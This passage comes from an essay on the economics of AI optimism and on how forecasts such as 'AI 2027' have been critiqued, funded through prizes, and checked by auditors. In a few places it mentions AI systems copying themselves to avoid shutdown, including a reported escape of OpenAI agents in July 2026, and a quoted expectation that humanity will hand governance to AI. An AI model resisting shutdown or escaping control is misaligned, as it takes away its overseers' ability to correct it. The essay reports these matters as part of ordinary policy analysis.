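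British workers eventually became far richer than their ancestors, as an optimist can point out, but it took a long time. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Wages then began to catch up while productivity kept rising and workers won the vote and the right to form unions. It isn't clear how much each of these contributed. Either way, someone who started work in 1780 didn't live to see the gains, so the long-run improvement is a poor defense of a forecast that gains will arrive within ten years.

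In the United States, the share of business income outside farming that goes to workers fell from above 60 percent in 2000 to 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Much of the fall came before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused most of it. Economists blame cheaper machinery, foreign competition and the growth of a few very profitable companies, and part of the decline may come from how statisticians count software and the income of the self-employed.

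A fall in labour's share of income also doesn't have to mean a fall in pay. Suppose the economy grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while labour's share drops from 54 percent to 10 percent. Total pay rises from 54 to 100, so workers are 85 percent better off on average. If the share drops to 3 percent instead, total pay falls to 30 and workers lose almost half their income. Pay stays the same if the share drops to 5.4 percent. A critic who predicts that AI will impoverish workers therefore has to estimate both growth and labour's share, and say what governments would do with taxes. People who own company shares can live on profits, but the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of those shares.

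The division of gains also affects how much danger is worth accepting. Suppose ten people each consume 1 unit and have the same risk aversion of 2 as before, so that a person who consumes *c* units has a yearly welfare of 7 − 1/*c*. AI then multiplies total output by ten.

- If they share the gain equally, each consumes 10 and average welfare rises from 6 to 6.9. That would justify a risk of up to 1 − 6/6.9 = 13 percent.
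- If one person takes the whole gain, that person consumes 91 and average welfare rises only to 6.1. That would justify a risk of 1.6 percent.

In the unequal case, the nine people who gain nothing have no reason to accept any risk. An argument that the gains will go to a few people therefore also strengthens the case for caution about catastrophe, although critics who focus on inequality and those who focus on extinction risk often treat each other as rivals for attention.

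### Whether people want the promised world

Even a large and fairly shared gain in output might not give people what they want. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, the economist Philip Trammell grants that people in countries with higher GDP, the usual measure of output, nearly always live better. But he argues that we can infer little from this about which of several possible technological futures would be best. He thinks that if someone could call from 2046 to say which of two futures had happened, we should often hope for the one with slower GDP growth.

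Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do after technology had solved every practical problem. People could adapt to losing paid work by learning to enjoy leisure. The harder problem is that much of leisure would lose its purpose too. People would have little reason to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to learn a language if a machine could put it in their heads. A robot might even look after children better than their parents could.

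Bostrom thinks such a life could still be very good. People could feel intense pleasure, appreciate beauty and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to use only a club to get a ball into a hole. Some purposes would survive because they depend on other people. For example, if your grandmother wants you to visit her, a robot can't do it for you.

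Evidence on how people live without needing to work is mixed. In the early 1930s, researchers studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the only factory had closed, and found that the unemployed borrowed fewer library books although they had far more time to read. But a study of Swedish lottery winners found that they were still more satisfied with their lives more than a decade after winning. Neither group shows what would happen if nobody's work were needed, because Marienthal's villagers were poor and had lost their place in society, while most lottery winners keep working and live among people who work.

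In Jones's model, with a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 6 at today's American consumption and 7 with infinite wealth. If a loss of purpose made life more than a seventh worse, even infinitely wealthy people would be worse off than Americans are now. Longer and healthier lives could make up for that loss, which is another reason to judge the medical forecast separately from the rest.

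Some people at AI companies expect humanity to give up control of its future as well as its work. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo quotes a man who builds AI at a large company. He told her that he didn't prefer permanent rule by an AI, which he hoped would be kind, but that he saw no alternative. She asks when most of humanity agreed to this, and finds that even the hopeful visions leave people little to decide.

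In a statement that Zvi quotes in *Being Against Handoverism*, Amodei calls turning governance over to AI "a terrible idea" and distinguishes it from letting AI drive a car or design a cancer drug. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's essays and the statements of other Anthropic leaders suggest otherwise. Amodei's sincerity matters less than whether he has a workable alternative. Zvi believes him, but thinks neither Anthropic nor anyone else has a stable plan for keeping people in charge of machines far smarter than they are, other than not building them.

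The journalist Kelsey Piper took up the same worry in a 2026 essay, "What happens if we build it and nobody dies?" Even if AI goes well and makes the economy a hundred or a thousand times larger, she finds little in the futurists' visions for most people to look forward to. She thinks that if AI becomes that powerful, people ought to be able to use it to build a world they are eager to live in. In *Humans Were Never in Control*, Hanania (2026) says he found her essay annoying, and he uses the subtitle to tell critics to "stop demanding the impossible".

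Hanania's title is partly true, since nobody voted for the industrial revolution and one person's vote rarely decides an election. But people acting together have banned child labour and removed bad governments, and they could lose that ability if they handed control to an AI. Whether Piper is demanding the impossible depends on which futures people can reach. If Zvi is right that every plan for keeping control of superintelligence is unstable, her better world may be out of reach, and we should then compare the promised world with one in which nobody builds superintelligence. If he is wrong, an optimist who offers people comfort without control is offering them less than they could have.

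## How rebuttals have been commissioned and checked

Prizes can fund criticism that no customer would buy, and two large funders of AI safety have offered them. Others have paid opponents to argue with each other, or employed permanent staff to examine new technologies.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed its views on AI. It was deciding how to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, and its staff thought outsiders had not examined its assumptions closely enough. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) listed the probabilities they wanted people to challenge.

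| Claim | Fund's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, people lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

Critics therefore knew in advance what would count as success. But the fund was judging its own mistakes, and Beckstead, one of its leaders, accepted that entrants might doubt it would admit to wasting tens of millions of dollars. So an independent panel of superforecasters would review the most popular entries and could award prizes the fund had wrongly refused.

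FTX filed for bankruptcy six weeks before the deadline. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead warned that entrants would probably never be paid. One entrant had already spent two weeks on research and planned to spend five more.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 for six winners. It asked how likely AGI was by 2043 and how likely catastrophe was if AGI arrived by 2070 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Beforehand, the judges' own estimates ranged from about 10 to 45 percent on the first question and 5 to 50 percent on the second. The judges based two thirds of the score on whether an essay changed their beliefs and one third on whether it clarified the concepts.

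The contest drew 135 entries and paid an average of $1,667 per entry. At that rate, the engineer who gave up $10,000 a month to write a rebuttal would recover about five days' income. To break even on a month's work, she would need a 27 percent chance of winning the average prize of $37,500. Prizes of this size therefore mostly reward people who would have written something anyway.

Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named two first-prize essays. In one, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that investors did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. People who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save, so lenders should demand higher interest. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is

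*r* = *ρ* + *γg*

where *g* is the growth of consumption, *γ* is risk aversion and *ρ* measures impatience, including the yearly chance of dying in a catastrophe. If *γ* is 1 and ordinary impatience is 1 percent, growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent. Growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent, and a 5 percent yearly risk of extinction with ordinary growth gives 8 percent. Long-term American government bonds were paying only about 1.5 percent after inflation in early 2023.

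Several readers thought this showed only that bond traders weren't thinking about AI. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, pointed out that the hope of a longer life might make people save more, which would lower interest rates. Ted Sanders defended the essay, arguing that investors lose money when they are wrong. He added that a 10 percent chance of capturing 10 percent of the value from doubling the world economy for ten years would be worth about $10 trillion, and that AI companies were investing far less. They have since increased their investment enormously, so that evidence is now much weaker.

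The other first prize went to Quintin Pope. Some people fear that AI's abilities will suddenly outgrow its training in good behaviour, as human abilities outgrew what evolution had selected for. Pope replied that humans advanced quickly because they began passing knowledge between generations, and that AI training has no similar step still to come. The four other winning essays also dealt with risk. Sanders entered the ten-step forecast he had written with Ari Allyn-Feuer, but it did not win a prize. He was disappointed that the judges seemed less interested in the question about dates.

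One of the third-prize essays, by Alex Bates, shows how much the choice of average can matter. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and another at 50 percent. The ordinary average is 25.5 percent. Bates instead used the geometric mean of the odds, which here are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1:

√(1/99 × 1) = 0.10, or a probability of about 9 percent

Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, defended this kind of average because it has predicted complex events well. He thought the bigger mistake was treating a forecaster's estimates for successive stages as independent.

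In a discussion of the results, Schukraft said people shouldn't think the winning essays had moved the judges' views "a ton". Some had won because they argued clearly for a conclusion the judges rejected. The announcement didn't identify which arguments the judges had accepted, and Zvi complained that readers therefore wouldn't know what to do with the results. Open Philanthropy separately gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its 2022 tournament. The institute hadn't produced this work for the contest, but Open Philanthropy called it the best recent challenge to its views.

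Both funders paid for criticism of their beliefs about AI timelines and dangers, but neither asked about the rest of the optimistic forecast, such as whether AI would cure diseases or end poverty.

### Opponents who work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree try to agree on evidence that would settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one on AI risk in April and May 2023, with money from Open Philanthropy. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the institute recruited 11 experts worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants read, talked and made forecasts for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried expert spent 31.

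| Median answer | Worried experts | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance that AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

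Even the small change in the worried experts' estimate had little to do with the discussion. Six of them lowered their figures, and three of those six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice after the release of GPT-4.

The project was more useful for finding where the two groups disagreed. Both could summarise the other's arguments well, and both expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about how long it would then take to reach AI far beyond human ability, how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, a doubt that applies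 equally to long optimistic arguments.

The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds. A good one for a worried expert might be an event with a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happened, the expert's estimate of catastrophe would fall from 25 to 6.2 percent, and if it didn't, the estimate would rise to 29.7 percent. The average is still 25 percent:

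(0.2 × 6.2) + (0.8 × 29.7) = 25

One of the best questions for resolving the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics said demonstrations would affect them more than theory, and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is that kind of demonstration, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

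Other collaborations between opponents have had mixed results too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent that nobody's had, and 41 percent that it was complicated, often because the work had shown when each side's theory held.

A cheaper method is to map the arguments without bringing the opponents together. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to compare what optimists and pessimists had said on Lex Fridman's podcast about extinction, jobs and human relationships. It found, as the institute had, that the two sides disagreed mainly about causes and predictions and much less about morals. This comparison can help listeners follow the debate, but it can't make the guests answer objections or say what would change their minds.

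### Two rival forecasts compared

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a two-day workshop with some of the people who wrote "AI 2027" and some who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. They tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years and failed. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which both groups published in Asterisk that November, lists what they agreed on. For example, they thought AI might match the best experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

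The two sides still disagreed about what would happen later. "AI 2027" forecast that progress would speed up dramatically once AI could do AI research by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that building AI able to do virtually everything people can would require long experience in the real world, and they accepted that their view would have failed if such an AI came into use within a decade. A serious rebuttal needs to say, as they did, what would prove it wrong.

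Opponents can agree on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. The two groups also thought that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. Within a year of their essay, AI had solved many of the leading open problems in mathematics.

### A physicist's critique of "AI 2027"

The "AI 2027" scenario describes fast and dangerous change, and one of its two endings is human extinction, so criticism of it does not rebut optimism. But the best-known critique, in which a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the calculations behind the scenario's dates in June 2025, shows what it takes to check a forecast properly.

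The forecasters wanted to know when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times faster and more cheaply than a person. One of their methods used METR's measure of the longest tasks, by the time a person would need, that AI completes 80 percent of the time. They set this "time horizon" at 15 minutes in early 2025 and assumed it would next double in 4.5 months. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of work, which takes about 16 doublings. At a steady pace that would take

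16 × 4.5 = 72 months

But the forecasters gave about 40 percent of their probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁶) / 0.1 = 37 months

Titotal pointed out that this curve reaches infinity after 45 months (4.5/0.1), whatever the starting horizon. A reader tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. That adds about 36 doublings, but on the accelerating curve they take only eight more months. When the reader ran the forecasters' full simulation, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

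Titotal also found that the supposedly steady curve accelerated, because the forecasters had added a separate effect for AI speeding up research. Run backwards, their equations implied that AI progress was 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had guessed that AI tools made it only 3 to 30 percent faster. Another curve fitted METR's 11 data points equally well but gave a horizon of a few months in 2030, by which time the forecasters' type of curve had already reached infinity.

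In the forecasters' preferred method, the simulation used their personal guesses instead of the curve they had fitted to AI's scores on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering. Titotal at first called this a falsehood, then found the guesses in one of their tables and apologised. A graph that the forecasters had shared widely also didn't come from their model. In the graph, each doubling got 15 percent easier instead of 10 percent, and two early data points that would have made the fit look worse were missing.

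Lifland agreed that the graph was unrepresentative and that the website should have explained the guesses. He also dropped an argument that actually pointed towards slower progress. He and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They first said the criticism wouldn't change their dates much, but Lifland later wrote that it might. His revised model put the arrival of the superhuman coder in 2030, about two years later than before. The forecasters still considered 2027 a serious possibility and thought their model was better than any other available.

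*Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi's reply, praised the work and accepted several of its points, including that the forecasters had understated their uncertainty. He mainly objected that titotal was judging the forecast by the standards of physics. He argued that people have to make decisions about AI now, and that a rough estimate with stated reasons is more useful than none. He also thought the accelerating curve was meant to describe a future in which AI helps with research, so nobody should expect it to work from a starting point of nanoseconds.

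This is a fair defence of making a forecast, but it supports this curve less well. The forecasters had given little evidence for the 10 percent figure, which had a large effect on the date. They came close to saying so in August 2026, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that using time horizons had "huge weaknesses", partly because people disagreed so much about whether the trend would accelerate.

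Zvi made a stronger point when he objected that titotal had criticized details that don't affect the result. For example, titotal attacked the assumed maximum score on RE-Bench, but the simulation never used the curve that included it. Zvi also disliked the word "bad" in titotal's title. The economist Tyler Cowen thought the episode showed that such forecasts should go through academic peer review. Zvi replied that titotal's post was itself peer review.

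The critique also took a lot of work. It covered only one of the scenario's five research appendices but was almost as long as the text it examined. Titotal read about 300 lines of code, derived equations the forecasters hadn't written down, drew about a dozen graphs and corresponded with the forecasters for weeks. Titotal did this in spare time, and only because the scenario kept spreading. Almost a million people had visited its website within weeks. If the work took 150 hours, the $500 came to $3.33 an hour.

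### What happened to the dates

The forecasters have changed their dates several times since then. Kokotajlo's median estimates show the pattern, although the milestone also changed.

| Published | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI that can do virtually everything people can | 2028 |
| November 2025 | The same | 2030 |
| Around the end of 2025 | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its programmers | Late 2029 |
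| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that a company would keep in preference to the best human researchers | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | The same | 2027 |

The estimates for 2025 come from Asterisk, and the two for AI that replaces programmers come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The project's rebuilt model of December 2025 forecast slower progress than Kokotajlo did. The Japanese technology editor 一色 reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026) that the model predicted AI that replaces programmers in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, partly because it allowed for shortages of electricity and chips. 一色 had thought the original scenario close to fortune-telling.

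The latest change came after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of "AI 2027". Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 percent.

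METR is uncertain about its estimate and wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters also published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors. But if both are roughly right, the original story has so far predicted events better than the corrected model did. Titotal was right that the calculations were unreliable, but an unreliable model can predict progress that is too slow as well as too fast, so the critique didn't show that 2027 was too early.

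### The Office of Technology Assessment

Prizes and blog posts depend on volunteers, but from 1972 to 1995 the US Congress had its own staff to assess technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress created it to get technical advice from a source other than the White House or companies with something to sell. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw the office, and congressional committees requested its studies. For each study, the staff assembled a panel of experts and interested parties, sent drafts to outside reviewers and set out options for Congress without recommending one. They produced about 750 reports on subjects from lie detectors to nuclear war.

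Some reports for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) rebutted optimistic forecasts. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles that he hoped would make them "impotent and obsolete". The following year, in a paper for OTA, the physicist Ashton Carter worked through how the proposed space weapons would find and destroy missiles and how the Soviet Union might respond, for example by building more missiles or making their rockets burn out faster. He concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to be a basis for national policy. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and OTA refused.

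OTA's staff could also save money by questioning ordinary purchases. Supporters credited its review of a plan to buy computers for the Social Security Administration with saving $368 million, which would have paid for more than sixteen years of OTA's work at its final budget of about $22 million a year.

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending, and they stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) the next year. Critics said its studies, which often took more than a year, arrived too late to help and that other agencies could do the same work. Some conservatives also thought it was biased, partly because of its reports on missile defence. Some Republicans, including Representative Amo Houghton, tried to save it. The closure shows that any official critic is vulnerable, because the politicians it annoys may control its budget.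 Similar offices still advise the British and German parliaments.

### Government institutes and outside auditors

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, took over part of OTA's role and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. Its assessments describe a technology's benefits, problems and policy options. They mostly deal with technology that exists or is close to use.

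Newer government bodies concentrate on AI's dangers. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models, for example to find out whether they could help someone attack computer networks or make biological weapons. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts first published in 2025 with the backing of some thirty countries, reviews the evidence on risks and deliberately omits the benefits.

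Outside auditors such as METR can test what a company says about its own models, if the company gives them access. METR's figure for Anthropic changed the "AI 2027" forecasters' minds more than any other evidence, which shows how much access can help a critic. The rival forecasters in Asterisk's essay both want regular independent audits and more technical expertise in government.

These tests mostly help assess whether the harms are manageable and how fast AI is improving. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon, for example, doesn't show whether poor countries will be able to afford the drugs it designs. Checking Amodei's forecast for medicine would take a mix of specialists, like the panels OTA assembled, and none of these institutes or auditors regularly assembles such a panel to examine this kind of forecast.
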